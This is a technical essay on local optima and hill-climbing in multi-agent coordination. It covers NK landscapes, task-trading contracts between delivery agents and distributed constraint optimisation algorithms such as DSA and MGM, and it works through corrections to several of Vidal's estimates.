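| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 84 | 43 | 132 |
| 7 | 665 | 573 | 770 |
| 15 | 3,855 | – | – |

A random landscape over $N$ two-state elements has an expected $2^N/(N+1)$ local optima, a formula that goes back to Kauffman and Levin (1987), in *Towards a General Theory of Adaptive Walks on Rugged Landscapes*. If the values of an allocation and its $b$ neighbours are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, each is equally likely to be the highest, so the allocation is a local optimum with probability $1/(b+1)$. Two-state elements have $2^N$ arrangements, each with $b = N$ neighbours. For $N = 12$, the expected number of local optima is 4,096/13, or about 315.

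These peaks also get worse as the group grows, which Kauffman and Levin present as a general limit on hill-climbing. When $K = N-1$, every score is an average of $N$ random numbers, and such averages cluster around 0.5 when $N$ is large. A peak is only the highest of $N+1$ of these averages, or about 0.64 for 12 elements and 0.57 for 100.

### Correcting the estimate for the sensors

Vidal asks how many local optima the sensor problem has and puts the chance that an allocation is one at $1/2^b$. The reasoning is that an allocation beats any given neighbour with probability 1/2, and that the $b$ comparisons multiply. They would if they were independent, but they all involve the value of the same allocation. An allocation that has beaten one neighbour probably has a high value, so it beats the next with probability 2/3 and the one after that with probability 3/4. The product is

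$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{2}{3}\cdot\frac{3}{4}\cdots\frac{b}{b+1} = \frac{1}{b+1}$$

Seven sensors with four states each have $4^7 = 16{,}384$ allocations, and each allocation has $b = 21$ neighbours. Vidal's probability gives 16,384/2²¹, or 0.008 local optima on average. The average can't be below 1, because the best allocation is always a local optimum (leaving ties aside). The correct probability for independent values, 1/22, gives an average of about 745. Pahujani and Krug (2025), in *Complexity and accessibility of random landscapes*, derive the same result for any number of states, along with the variance. For the seven sensors the standard deviation is about 17, so nearly all random landscapes of this size have between 690 and 800 local optima.

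The mistake is easy to miss because Vidal also writes the number of allocations as $b^{|S|}$ here, where $|S|$ is the number of sensors, although the paper earlier gives it as $4^{|S|}$. For seven sensors the two errors nearly cancel, and the printed expression gives 859. For ten sensors it gives about 550,000, but the correct figure is about 34,000.

Two of Vidal's conclusions depend on this estimate, so they fail too. One is the chance that a local optimum is also the global one, which Vidal also puts at $1/2^b$, or one in two million for seven sensors. A local optimum picked at random from 745 has a 1/745 chance of being the global one, though hill-climbing doesn't reach all of them equally often.

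Vidal also argues that search time grows linearly with the number of sensors. He works outwards from the local optima. If one allocation in $2^b$ is a local optimum and each has $b$ neighbours, covering all the allocations takes $d$ steps, where $b^d$ exceeds $2^b$, so $d$ must be more than $b \log_b 2$, which is 4.8 for seven sensors. Even this grows a little more slowly than $b$. With the corrected probability, $b^d$ only has to exceed $b+1$, and $d$ is barely above 1 however many sensors there are. But neither number measures how long a climb takes, because hill-climbing does not necessarily lead to the nearest local optimum. On a landscape of independent values, a step to a randomly chosen better neighbour on average halves the share of allocations that are better still, so the number of steps grows roughly with the logarithm of $b$. On other landscapes the climb can be exponentially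 long.

Vidal's argument that global hill-climbing reaches a local optimum doesn't depend on the estimate, and neither do the simulation results.

The figure of 745 does not predict the number of local optima for real sensors, because their neighbouring allocations have similar totals. Turning a sensor affects only the targets in the sector it leaves and the one it turns to. Vidal concedes that most systems have some correlation of this kind, and Kauffman and Levin treat independent values as a baseline for the same reason. If no sensor's best state depended on the others, each would be in its best state with probability 1/4 and there would be exactly one local optimum. Real sensors presumably have between 1 and 745. Vidal proposed treating a high success rate in the simulation as a sign of a smooth landscape, but with fixed bids the sensors climb a smooth landscape whatever the group's true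 landscape is like.

### Who depends on whom

For landscapes between these extremes, Ghafari, Castro Cabrera and colleagues (2026), in *Epistatic strength, modularity, and locus heterogeneity shape the number of local optima*, measure interdependence with a single number, $\gamma$. It is the correlation between the effect of a change and the effect of the same change after one other element has switched. If the interactions are spread evenly over all the elements and the values are normally distributed, the expected number of peaks is

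$$2^N \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \varphi(x)\, \Phi_0\!\left(x\sqrt{\frac{1-\gamma}{1+\gamma}}\right)^{N} dx$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi_0$ its cumulative distribution. When $\gamma = 0$, the integral is $1/(N+1)$, as in the equal-chances argument. When $\gamma = 1$, it is $1/2^N$ and there is one peak, so Vidal's formula would have been right for two-state servers that don't affect one another. For 12 elements and $\gamma = 0.5$, the formula gives about 76 peaks.

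The number of local optima also depends on which elements interact. Ghafari and colleagues find that grouping the interactions into separate blocks raises the number somewhat, because each block has its own local optima and these combine. Confining the interactions to a small share of the elements sharply reduces the number, even if the average interdependence stays the same. Those few elements act as the hubs from the discussion of long climbs, and each setting of the hubs allows at most one local optimum. Sixty two-state servers with five hubs therefore have at most 32 local optima, while 60 fully interdependent ones have about $2 \times 10^{16}$.

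Larger steps also remove local optima. *Universality classes of interaction structures for NK fitness landscapes* (2017) defines a stricter peak that no change of up to $D$ elements at once can improve, which is the same idea as $k$-optimality. With seven four-state sensors, there are 210 ways to change one or two of them. By the same equal-chances argument, a random landscape has about 78 allocations (16,384/211) that changing one or two sensors cannot improve, compared with 745 that changing one sensor cannot improve. But checking that no improvement is left requires evaluating 210 alternatives instead of 21, which takes ten times as many messages if the agents poll one another separately about each.

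### Patches

In *Divide to Coordinate*, Kauffman, Macready and Dickinson (1994) split the elements into groups, or patches. An element changes if that improves the total for its own patch, whatever the effect on other patches. This rule is global hill-climbing when a single patch contains every element, and individual hill-climbing when each element is its own patch. Intermediate patch sizes give rules between the two. Kauffman and colleagues found that a system divided into patches can do better than one that uses global hill-climbing.

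Two elements are enough to show how selfishness can help.

| First element | Second element | First's contribution | Second's contribution | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 8 |

Starting from (0, 0), global climbing stays at 4, since switching either element lowers the total. If each element is its own patch, the first switches to gain 1, and the second loses 2. The second then switches as well, which brings the total to 8, where neither gains by switching again. Selfish moves can therefore provide an escape from a local optimum, as random downhill steps do in simulated annealing. They can just as easily undo a good arrangement, or go on forever, as they do with the consumers who share one server. According to Leonardo's *At Home in The Universe*, a review of Kauffman's book of that title, patches that are too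 large freeze on a local optimum ("the Stalinist regime") and patches that are too small never settle ("the leftist Italian limit").

Campbell, Feeney and colleagues (2008), in *Exploring modularity and hierarchy in the NK-landscape*, repeated part of the experiment. They used a grid of 120 by 120 elements that wraps round at the edges, with each element depending on its $K$ nearest neighbours. Contributions were costs, so lower is better, and a random arrangement averages 0.5. The table gives the average cost for some of their square patches. It also gives the messages an element needs to poll everyone in its patch whom its change would affect, counting a question and a reply for each. (Keeping neighbours informed of one another's states takes further messages.)

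| Side of patch | Cost, K = 4 | Cost, K = 12 | Messages per poll, K = 12 | Cost, K = 24 | Messages per poll, K = 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.409 | 0.472 | 0 | 0.485 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.288 | 0.327 | 16 | 0.410 | 27 |
| 10 | 0.286 | 0.307 | 20 | 0.357 | 37 |
| 20 | 0.286 | 0.312 | 22 | 0.339 | 42 |
| 120 (whole grid) | 0.285 | 0.315 | 24 | 0.344 | 48 |

Purely individual climbing does very badly here. With $K = 24$ it hardly improves on a random arrangement. Patches of 10 by 10 beat the whole grid by 2.6% when $K = 12$, and patches of 20 by 20 beat it by 1.5% when $K = 24$. With $K = 4$ no patch size does better than the whole grid. Campbell and colleagues stress that these gains are small, and the averages come from only three landscapes for each value of $K$. The saving in messages is larger but also modest, about a sixth for the best patches at $K = 12$. Global climbing already needs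 few messages on a grid like this, because an element only has to query the few others it affects.

Patches worked better as a first stage than on their own. On ten grids of 4 by 4 elements, Campbell and colleagues tried every possible starting arrangement. Climbing on the whole grid reduced the cost by 0.191 on average, while using 2 by 2 patches alone reduced it by 0.134. Starting with 2 by 2 patches, then merging them into 2 by 4 patches and finally into the whole grid, reduced it by 0.208. This sequence did better than global climbing alone on all ten grids. Agents might therefore do well to bargain locally at first and consult more widely once the small groups have settled, though sixteen elements is a very small test.

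### Searchers that copy the best

Agents can also cooperate by each improving a complete arrangement of their own and comparing results. This differs from service allocation, where each server controls only its own state, but it shows how useful broadcasting scores is.

In Fontanari's simulations, $M$ searchers each start with a random string of 12 binary digits and broadcast its score. On each turn, a searcher copies one differing digit from the best string in the group with probability $p$. Otherwise it flips one of its own digits at random, without checking whether that helps. The search ends when any searcher finds the best of the 4,096 strings. Searchers that never copy need about 4,570 turns in total, however rugged the landscape is, as long as the group isn't very large.

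On a smooth landscape, five searchers who always copied needed about one fiftieth of that, roughly 90 turns and as many broadcasts. On a landscape with five peaks, ten searchers who copied 99% of the time typically got stuck at the second-highest peak for most of the run, and any who left it soon returned by copying. On a landscape with 53 peaks, groups of more than 12 who copied 80% of the time never found the best string, while much smaller groups still did better than independent searchers. For any group size, Fontanari could find a copying rate that let the group do at least as well as independent search, but that rate fell as the group grew.

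Slowing the spread of scores can have the same effect as copying less. Reia and colleagues arranged 16 searchers in four different networks, with each searcher in contact with three others. The choice of network made no difference on smooth landscapes. On rugged ones, the network where scores spread fastest performed worst, with an average of 2.2 steps between two members. The best network averaged 3.35 steps and consisted of loosely connected clusters. Since every searcher had three contacts in both, the difference came from how the contacts were arranged.

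Reia, Aquino and Fontanari (2019), in *The surprising little effectiveness of cooperative algorithms in parallel problem solving*, compared imitation and two evolutionary algorithms with blind search, in which each searcher draws a new random string every time and needs no messages. With 12 digits and $K = 9$, blind search matched or beat all three at every group size they tried. It also did so when they stopped the search early and compared the best strings found.

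Blind search is also a weak baseline. It takes 4,096 draws on average to find the best string, and going through the list in order takes about half as many. On the smooth landscape, imitation with the best settings took about a twentieth of the computation of blind search, but plain hill-climbing from a random start needs only six changes, because half of the 12 digits are already right. The comparison on rugged landscapes leaves out hill-climbing with restarts, which would have been a more natural baseline. The cooperative methods also looked better on larger problems. When Reia, Aquino and Fontanari went from 12 digits with $K = 3$ to 21 digits with $K = 6$, the average number of peaks rose from 27 to 3,075, but their share of all strings fell from 0.7% to 0.15%, and searchers got stuck less often.

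### Teams that check before they change

Agents in more recent NK studies use some judgment. *The benefits of coordination in (over)adaptive virtual teams* (Blanco-Fernández, Leitner and Rausch, 2022) simulates teams of three that face 12 linked decisions, four for each member. Half of a member's utility comes from its own four decisions and half from the other eight. In autonomous teams, all three members choose at once, each assuming that the others will repeat their last choices. In coordinated teams, each member proposes its two favourite options. The team combines the members' first choices, then their second choices, and adopts a combination only if every member expects to gain from it.

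That is stricter than global hill-climbing, since one member who stands to lose can block a change that would help the team. But it protects the team from conflicting changes made at the same time. When members learned new options very quickly, performance fell, though less in coordinated teams than in autonomous ones. This is probably because members with more options change their choices more often, which makes last round's choices a poorer guide to this round's. Whether coordination improved the overall result depended on how the decisions were linked, so Blanco-Fernández and colleagues don't recommend it in every case.

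*From Individual to Social Imitation* (Almirall and Tucci, 2026) simulates companies that search on their own until they get stuck, then copy either from particular competitors or from a shared catalogue of practices common among successful companies. Copying blindly from the catalogue never worked better than copying a competitor blindly, because a practice that suits one company can harm another whose other choices differ. Companies that first tested whether a practice would fit did better than blind copiers, and the advantage grew with interdependence. Most of the gain came from testing about eight candidates. The source mattered more on larger landscapes, where the catalogue offered more variety. Testing pieces taken from competitors was the best method on 31% of the smallest landscapes but on only 6 to 8% of the larger ones. The average over all companies could rise even if only a minority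 could run such tests, but the companies that copied blindly did not benefit.

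## Agents that trade delivery tasks

A server that switches to another service can hurt consumers who did not agree to the change. A trade of delivery tasks affects only the agents who agree to it, so individual hill-climbing is much safer in this setting, although it can still stop far from the best allocation.

Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1996), in *Mechanism design for automated negotiation, and its application to task oriented domains*, define a family of such problems called task-oriented domains. Each domain has a set of tasks, a list of agents and a cost function $c$, where $c(X)$ is the cost to one agent of carrying out the set of tasks $X$. Having no tasks costs nothing, and adding tasks never lowers the cost. Every agent starts with some tasks and could carry them all out alone, at a cost that doesn't depend on what the others do. In one example, the agents are letter carriers who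 start and end their rounds at the post office. They can carry any number of letters, and their cost is the distance they travel. A carrier who already passes an address can take another carrier's letter there without travelling further.

Zlotkin and Rosenschein wrote about agents that have different owners and might hide or invent letters to get a better deal. The agents here cooperate and report their costs truthfully. Each may have its own cost function, and global utility is the negative of the total cost. Two allocations are neighbours if they differ only in which agent holds one letter.

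### Consent and payment

If two agents trade and neither loses, global utility rises by the amount they gain together, since no other agent's utility changes. The trading therefore always stops, as global hill-climbing does. In *Task Allocation Search*, Vidal says that when agents trade one task at a time, every trade raises global utility, but the group often gets stuck in a local optimum.

Why would a carrier accept a letter at all? Taking one can't lower its cost and usually raises it, so unless the address is on its way, it needs something in return. That can be another letter or a payment. Sandholm (1993) bases bids on marginal cost, the amount by which an agent's own cost would change. Suppose agent $r$, who holds the tasks $T_r$, might hand the tasks $T$ to agent $q$, who holds $T_q$. As Vidal, in *Contract Net Task Allocation*, sets out, the relevant amounts are

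$$\text{added cost for } q = c_q(T_q \cup T) - c_q(T_q)$$

$$\text{saving for } r = c_r(T_r) - c_r(T_r \setminus T)$$

A payment can leave both agents better off only if the saving is larger than the added cost, in which case any payment between those two amounts does so. Dunne (2011), in *Extremal Behaviour in Multiagent Contract Negotiation*, accordingly defines a deal as individually rational when it raises total utility. With payments, individual and global hill-climbing therefore accept the same deals.

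Individual and global hill-climbing also take the same number of messages here, because two carriers can exchange a proposal and an answer to find out whether a trade helps the group, without polling anyone else. Finding a partner takes more messages. With $n$ agents and $m$ tasks, there are $(n-1)m$ ways to move one task, so 16 agents with 32 tasks have 480. Asking about each one separately takes 960 messages, and the group needs to do that at least once to confirm that no improvement is left.

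Without payments, the individual rule is stricter than the global one. Suppose a swap would raise one agent's cost from 1 to 2 and lower the other's from 100 to 1. The total would fall from 101 to 3, but the first agent would refuse. Maudet and co-authors study swaps between agents who each hold exactly one item. They find that these swaps can leave the group far from the best total, but that no other method that requires every agent's consent can guarantee a better worst case.

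### Two carriers with the wrong letters

Payments don't prevent local optima. Suppose agents A and B have these costs for two letters, x and y:

| | No letters | x only | y only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to A | 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| Cost to B | 0 | 4 | 1 | 9 |

A holds y and B holds x, for a total cost of 8. If A hands y to B, A's cost falls to 0 but B's rises to 9, so the total rises to 9. A could pay B at most the 4 it saves, but B would need at least 5. Handing x to A fails for the same reason. If the two swap letters, however, each has a cost of 1 and the total falls to 2. The starting allocation is therefore 1-optimal but not 2-optimal, and improving it takes a joint move like those in the 2-opt algorithms for networks of agents.

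The trap requires that delivering both letters together take much more walking than delivering them separately. This can't happen when carriers have to return to the post office, because a carrier with both letters can always make a separate round trip for each. Zlotkin and Rosenschein use the term subadditive for cases like this, where combining two sets of tasks never takes more work than doing them separately. Deliveries may not be subadditive if carriers don't have to return. For example, if two addresses are each a mile from the post office in opposite directions, delivering to either one takes a one-mile walk, but delivering to both takes three miles.

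With subadditive costs, two agents who hold one letter each can't get stuck this way. If a swap would lower the total cost, at least one of the letters must cost its new carrier less than its old one, and handing over only that letter also lowers the total.

Larger loads can still keep a group from finding a shorter total distance. Suppose two carriers each hold two letters for the same village, and the round trip is ten miles. If one carrier hands over a single letter, both still make the trip and the total stays at 20 miles. The total falls to ten only if one carrier hands over both letters. A group that makes one-letter trades only when they lower the total never makes the first trade, so it stays at 20.

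Single-letter trades are always enough to reach the best allocation if the cost of each letter to an agent doesn't depend on what else the agent holds. Each letter can then move separately to the agent that can deliver it at the lowest cost.

### Larger deals

Sandholm distinguished four basic types of contract and a fifth that combines them. The table shows the number of possible deals when 16 agents hold two tasks each.

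| Contract | What changes hands in one deal | Possible deals |
|---|---|---|
| Single task (O, for "original") | One task from one agent to another | 480 |
| Cluster (C) | Several tasks from one agent to another | 240 |
| Swap (S) | One task in each direction between two agents | 480 |
| Multi-agent (M) | Tasks among three or more agents | 8,960 in which three agents pass one task each in a circle, plus others |
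| Combined (OCSM) | Any tasks among any agents | About 3.4 × 10³⁸ |

A swap solves the two-letter problem, and a cluster contract solves the village problem. But local optima can remain even if the agents may use all four basic contract types, because some useful deals fit none of them. For example, an agent may need to give away two tasks and take one in return.

Combined contracts remove local optima because they let the group move from any allocation to any other in one deal. If the current allocation isn't the best, a deal that moves straight to the best one raises the total, and with suitable payments every agent accepts it. So the agents stop only at the best allocation, and they don't have to choose their deals carefully to reach it.

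Deals that help are hard to find. With single-task contracts, the 16 agents have 480 deals to check, but with combined contracts they have to choose among all $16^{32}$ allocations, less the current one. Vidal notes that the best allocation is then always one step away, but the agents still have to find that step. When the total is near its maximum, almost every deal lowers it, and checking that no deal raises it amounts to searching the whole problem.

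In practice, agents have to settle for smaller deals. In experiments that allowed only one basic type of contract at a time, single-task contracts led to the best stopping points when there were many agents relative to tasks, and cluster contracts did when there were few. Zheng and Koenig's *K-Swaps* offers an intermediate option for cooperative agents. Its algorithm constructs every exchange of a certain form that involves several agents at once and lowers the team's cost. Each agent does much of the calculation by itself and typically sends the others only a small part of its results.

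### How long trading can take

Even if single-item trades can reach a good allocation, they may need very many steps. If trades don't have to raise the total, any reallocation of $m$ items takes at most $m$ of them, since each item has to move at most once. Dunne proves that if every trade must raise the total, some reallocations between just two agents take at least

$$\frac{77}{256}\,2^m - 2$$

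trades, for $m \geq 7$. With 20 items, that is 315,390 trades instead of 20. At two messages per trade, the agents send at least 630,780 messages, even if they never make a proposal that fails.

To prove this, Dunne constructs a long path of allocations in which only adjacent ones differ by a single item. The first allocation on the path has a total utility of 1, the second 2, and so on, while every allocation off the path has 0. At each step, only one single-item trade raises the total, so the agents must follow the whole path. Dunne's example with four items has a path of eight allocations. The first and last differ in only three items, but the agents need seven trades to get between them, because one item changes hands three times and another is traded away and then returned.

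Dunne calls these utilities highly artificial. Still, a slightly weaker exponential bound holds even if extra items never make an agent worse off, so that restriction isn't enough to make trading fast. It is also NP-hard to decide in advance whether any sequence of improving single-item trades leads to a given better allocation, so no known method for deciding this is fast in every case.

Allowing more agents to take part in each deal can greatly reduce the number of deals needed. For any number $k$ above a small minimum, Dunne constructs a reallocation that $k$ agents can make in one deal. The same reallocation takes exponentially many deals if each is limited to $k-1$ agents, and is impossible if each is limited to $k-2$.

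*Algorithms for Distributed Winner Determination In Combinatorial Auctions* (Narumanchi and Vidal, 2006) compares hill-climbing with complete search in a related problem. Each agent sells one good, buyers bid for bundles, and a bid succeeds only if the seller of every good in the bundle accepts it. In the hill-climbing version, sellers prefer the bid with the highest price per good. If one buyer offers 6 for the first good and another offers 10 for both, or 5 per good, the first seller accepts the 6 and the second good goes unsold.

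Complete search always finds the best set of bids. The sellers form a chain, and each tries all its options and passes every partial result to the next. Suppose each of 20 sellers has one bid for its own good and can either accept it or not sell. The sellers then send just over a million requests down the chain and as many replies back, although each could have accepted its bid without searching. Narumanchi and Vidal also try a compromise that splits the sellers into groups. Each group searches completely but ignores bids that involve sellers in other groups, so the search can miss the best result if that result depends on one of those bids.

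### Agents that accept a loss

A group can also escape a local optimum through single-task trades if agents sometimes accept a loss. Suppose the two carriers make no payments to each other. At each turn, a randomly chosen carrier proposes the one-letter trade that lowers its own cost most, and the other accepts if its cost would rise by no more than $L$.

| Largest loss an agent accepts | What happens from the starting total of 8 |
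|---|---|
| L below 5 | The total stays at 8 |
| L from 5 to just under 8 | The total rises to 9, falls to 2 and stays there |
| L of 8 or more | The total keeps moving between 2 and 9, and averages about 6.67 |

With $L = 5$, B accepts letter y although its cost rises from 4 to 9. On its next turn, B hands x to A, which lowers B's cost to 1. Neither agent can then pass on its remaining letter, because that would raise the other agent's cost by 8. But if agents accept losses of 8, they leave the best allocation as readily as the bad one.

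Vidal tested this idea in 2004 with 16 agents and 32 tasks. The agents belonged to teams of equal size, from 16 teams of one agent to one grand team, and tried to raise their team's average utility:

$$\text{teamUtil}(i, S) = \frac{1}{|\text{team}(i)|} \sum_{j \in \text{team}(i)} u_j(S)$$

Here $S$ is the current allocation and $u_j$ is the negative of agent $j$'s cost. At each step, a randomly chosen agent looked for the best way to give one task to another agent or take one from it. The other agent agreed if its own team would lose no more than $L$, which Vidal varied from 0 to 1. Agents made no payments. Vidal also varied how many of the 32 tasks each agent could do, from 6 to 30. For every combination, Vidal ran 1,000 searches of 500 steps and averaged the total cost over the last five states.

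Agents with $L$ between 0.4 and 0.6 reached the lowest costs. Those with $L = 0$ usually did worst, and those with $L = 1$ often did badly too. The best results generally came with two to eight teams, though teams of one or two also did well if $L$ was about 0.4. The pattern was similar for 32 agents with 64 tasks, and when each agent had its own cost function instead of a shared one.

The grand team follows the global rule. All its members want the same thing, so they make a trade only if it lowers the total cost, whatever the value of $L$. In most of the settings Vidal tried, smaller teams reached lower costs than the grand team. Their advantage was smaller when agents could do more of the tasks.

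Vidal finds it counter-intuitive that $L = 0$ does so badly, since every trade then raises global utility. But without payments, that setting also rules out many trades that would raise it. If one team would gain 0.5 and another of the same size would lose 0.1, the second refuses, while a grand team would make the trade. Raising $L$ to 0.4 therefore allows trades that raise global utility at one team's expense, as well as some that lower it. Vidal's experiment doesn't separate these effects. The grand team already makes every kind of trade that raises global utility, though, so where smaller teams beat it, the trades that lowered global utility probably helped.

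Vidal compares $L$ to the temperature in simulated annealing, but they are only partly alike. With $L = 0.4$, an agent always accepts a loss of 0.39 and never accepts one of 0.41, whereas annealing at a temperature of 0.4 would accept either loss a little over a third of the time. Annealing's decision is also based on the whole group's loss, while $L$ limits the loss of only one team. Finally, $L$ stays constant, while the temperature in annealing falls.

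The best results came from settings in which only a small share of the runs reached a stable state. Vidal concludes that designers should look more closely at protocols that never do, but concedes that the communication they require might outweigh the gain. Such a protocol could keep a record of the best allocation so far and return to it at the end. After each trade, the two agents could report their combined change in cost to a record keeper, adding one message per trade.

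The grand team can evaluate a trade here with as few messages as a team of one. A trade changes only the costs of the two agents making it, so an agent only needs to know its own change in cost and, if its partner is on the same team, the partner's. Vidal also expects small teams to save messages, because an agent needs to know its teammates' states to work out the team's utility, but evaluating a trade here doesn't require knowing all those states.

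The teams resemble the patches of Kauffman and colleagues. Patches never accept a loss to benefit one another, so Vidal is surprised that $L = 0$ does badly. But $L = 1$ is the closer match, because a patch can't block its neighbours' changes.

### How far to trust the 2004 results

Vidal's printed acceptance rule has an agent accept a trade when its team's loss is at least $L$, but in the text the loss must be at most $L$. The results fit the text. The printed rule would block every useful trade in a grand team, yet Vidal reports that the grand team reached the same cost for every value of $L$. The printed program also lets an agent choose the least harmful trade when none would help, although Vidal writes that agents never do this.

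The team average raises a more serious doubt. Every agent's cost lies between 0 and 1, so a trade can lower the average of a team of four by at most 0.25. For teams that large, setting $L$ to 0.4 or to 1 should make no difference, because agents accept everything either way. Yet Vidal reports that $L = 1$ did worse regardless of the number of teams. The cost scales on Vidal's charts also run to 24, although 16 agents can't have a total cost above 16. The simulation may have used a different formula from the printed one, so the specific range of 0.4 to 0.6 deserves less confidence than the general finding that a moderate willingness to lose helped.

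The results are also limited because Vidal gave every set of tasks a random cost, so an agent with ten tasks was as likely to have a low cost as an agent with one. This violates Zlotkin and Rosenschein's condition that extra tasks never lower the cost. It also let agents with $L = 0$ trade without payments, because taking on a task often made an agent better off. On a real delivery round, one more letter usually changes the distance only a little. Such gradual changes probably create fewer local optima where agents get stuck, so accepting losses may help less.

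### Scheduling engineers at BT

The telecommunications company BT faced a practical version of the problem when assigning engineers to jobs. Tsang, Gosling and colleagues developed a protocol for it called RECONNET, which they describe in *Retractable Contract Network for Distributed Scheduling* (2005). Each region has a buyer, a program responsible for the jobs there, and a seller, which manages the engineers. Buyers invite sellers to bid for jobs and then make them offers. Once a seller accepts, the buyer can't cancel.

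Agents that build a schedule this way can easily get stuck. One buyer may take an engineer whom a second buyer needs more, even though another engineer could do the first buyer's job almost as well. RECONNET therefore lets the second buyer pay the first buyer and the seller to release the contract. As in task trading, the payment lets agents give something up when others gain more.

Each region has hundreds of jobs and engineers, and most engineers could do most jobs, so the agents can't exchange messages about every possible match. A seller describes each available engineer by distance from the job and by preference for that type of work, rated from 1 to 9. It leaves out any engineer who does worse than another on both. This leaves at most nine bids per job, apart from ties, because only the nearest engineer at each preference level can be worth offering. Tsang and colleagues also subtract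 an amount for communication from each buyer's utility, so a buyer has a reason to stop looking when further improvements aren't worth the messages. On problems of realistic size, the system took 5 to 15 minutes to produce a schedule.

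## Networks of agents that talk only to their neighbours

When two carriers trade a letter, nobody else's cost changes, so they can tell whether the trade helps the group. Most service choices affect more than two agents, but often only a few nearby ones. Distributed constraint optimisation is the standard model for such cases. Under one condition, agents in this model can follow the global rule while exchanging messages only with their neighbours.

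Each agent in the model sets a variable, which is its state, and costs attach to pairs of linked agents. The group tries to make the total cost as low as possible:

$$F(a) = \sum_{(i,j)} f_{ij}(a_i, a_j)$$

The sum runs over all the links, and $f_{ij}(a_i, a_j)$ is the cost on the link between agents $i$ and $j$ when they are in states $a_i$ and $a_j$. Lowering cost is the same as raising utility. For example, the agents might be radio transmitters that each pick a channel, with a link costing 1 if the transmitters at its ends pick the same one. According to Fioretto and colleagues, the usual assumptions are that an agent knows which states its neighbours can choose and what its own links cost, and that it communicates only with its neighbours. Finding the best allocation is NP-hard, so large groups generally settle for hill-climbing.

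### When both ends of a link count the same cost

Suppose both agents on a link count its full cost as their own. If only one agent changes state, only the costs on its links change, and its neighbours together save as much as it does. A change therefore helps the agent exactly when it helps the group, so the individual and global rules coincide. Game theorists call this a potential game. *Asymmetric Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems* (Grinshpoun, Grubshtein and colleagues, 2013) points out that the stable states are then the same as the local optima.

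An agent needs only its neighbours' current states to find a good change. It can work out the effect on its neighbours itself, because it already has the costs on the links they share. A network of 200 agents with 10 neighbours each has 1,000 links, so it takes 2,000 messages for every agent to send its state to its neighbours. Sending it to all the other agents would take 39,800.

### DSA and MGM

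Taking turns would be slow with 200 agents, so the two best-known methods let many agents move at once.

In the Distributed Stochastic Algorithm (DSA), every agent sends its state to its neighbours in each round, receives theirs and looks for a better state. If it finds one, it switches with probability $p$. This randomness keeps neighbours from always switching together. Suppose two transmitters are on the same channel and only one other channel is free. If both always switch, they collide forever. If each switches with probability 0.5, there is a one-half chance in each round that exactly one switches, so the conflict lasts two rounds on average. With $p = 0.8$, it lasts about three, because the two switch together more often.

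The Maximum Gain Message algorithm (MGM) adds a second exchange of messages to each round. After learning its neighbours' states, an agent works out the most it could save by switching and sends them that number. It switches only if its saving is larger than each of theirs, with the agents' index numbers breaking ties.

MGM never makes the total worse, because two neighbours never move in the same round. When an agent moves, its neighbours' states stay the same, so it saves exactly what it calculated, and the total falls by the sum of the savings. Suppose three agents in a chain could save 5, 3 and 4. The two at the ends move, the one in the middle waits, and the total falls by 9. The agent with the largest saving in the whole network can always move, so the search stops only at a local optimum, where no agent can save anything by moving alone.

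| Method | Exchanges per round | Messages per round (200 agents, 10 neighbours each) |
|---|---|---|
| DSA | 1 | 2,000 |
| MGM | 2 | 4,000 |
| All agents report to all others | 1 | 39,800 |

DSA can use even fewer messages if the agents have another way to stay synchronized, because each agent then needs to send its state only when that state changes. Despite MGM's guarantee, DSA usually finds better allocations when costs are symmetric. Its random choices can move the group out of a poor local optimum, while MGM stays at the first one it reaches.

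### Moving in pairs

Pearce and Tambe give a small example of how MGM can get stuck in *Quality Guarantees on k-Optimal Solutions for Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems*. Three agents form a chain, and each can be in state 0 or 1. The first link gives a reward of 10 if both its agents are in state 0 and 5 if both are in state 1. The second link gives 20 if both are in state 0 and 11 if both are in state 1. A link between agents in different states gives no reward.

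If all three agents are in state 1, the total is 16, and any single switch lowers it to 11 or less. But if the second and third agents switch together, the total rises to 20, and the first agent can then raise it to 30 by switching alone.

MGM-2 allows such joint moves. Some agents offer to change state together with a neighbour, and the neighbour looks for the best joint change. A pair moves only if its saving is larger than any reported by the neighbours of either partner. Rachmut, Zivan and Yeoh (2024), in *Latency-Aware 2-Opt Monotonic Local Search for Distributed Constraint Optimization*, count five exchanges per round, while MGM has two. The additional messages pass only between possible partners. If each agent makes at most one offer per round, offers, replies and confirmations add at most 600 messages to MGM's 4,000 in the example network. The extra waiting and the size of the offers,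 which have to describe the agent's options, are larger burdens than the added messages. Rachmut and colleagues' own method derives the pairs from a random ordering of the agents, so no agent has to send messages to find a partner. They designed it for networks in which messages arrive late.

### How good a k-optimal allocation must be

MGM-2 stops at a 2-optimal allocation, which no one or two agents can improve. Pearce and Tambe were the first to prove how good a $k$-optimal allocation must be compared with the best one. If no link has a negative reward, and $R(a)$ and $R(a^*)$ are the total rewards of a $k$-optimal allocation and the best allocation for $n$ agents, then

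$$R(a) \ge \frac{k-1}{2n-k-1}\, R(a^*)$$

For $k = 1$ the guarantee is zero. For example, if each link has value only when the agents at both ends are in state 1, a group with every agent in state 0 has a total value of zero. No agent can raise that total by changing only its own state.

The bound is better for some networks. In a ring it is $(k-1)/(k+1)$, however many agents there are, and the case $k = 2$ shows where it comes from. For each of the $n$ pairs of neighbours, imagine switching only that pair to the states it has in the best allocation. None of these $n$ trial allocations can have a total above $R(a)$, because the current allocation is 2-optimal. Now consider a single link. In one trial, both its ends switch, and it is worth as much as in the best allocation. In $n-3$ trials neither end switches, and its value doesn't change. In the other two trials one end switches, and the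 link is worth at least zero. Adding up all the links gives

$$n\,R(a) \ge R(a^*) + (n-3)\,R(a)$$

so $R(a)$ is at least a third of the best total. In a star, where every agent has a link only to the one in the centre, the bound is $(k-1)/(n-1)$.

| Network | Guaranteed share, k = 2 | Guaranteed share, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ring of any size | 33% | 50% |
| Star, 10 agents | 11% | 22% |
| Star, 200 agents | 0.5% | 1% |
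| Any network, 10 agents | 5.9% | 12.5% |
| Any network, 200 agents | 0.25% | 0.5% |

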